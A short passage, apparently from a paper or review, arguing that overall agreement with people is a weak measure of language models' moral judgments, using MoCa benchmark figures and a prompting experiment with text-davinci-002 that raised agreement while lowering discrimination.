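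Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for these comparisons. In MoCa, GPT-4 had the highest agreement on the moral stories, at 41.9%. Nie and colleagues sorted answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and people's answers to 29 of the 62 stories were classed as ambiguous, so a program that always returned "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. They also searched for prompts that would increase agreement. Telling text-davinci-002 that "James is a consequentialist" before asking for his answers raised its agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%. But the same prompt made it worse at telling apart the stories most people approved of and those most people rejected. Its score on that measure fell from 0.67 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5.
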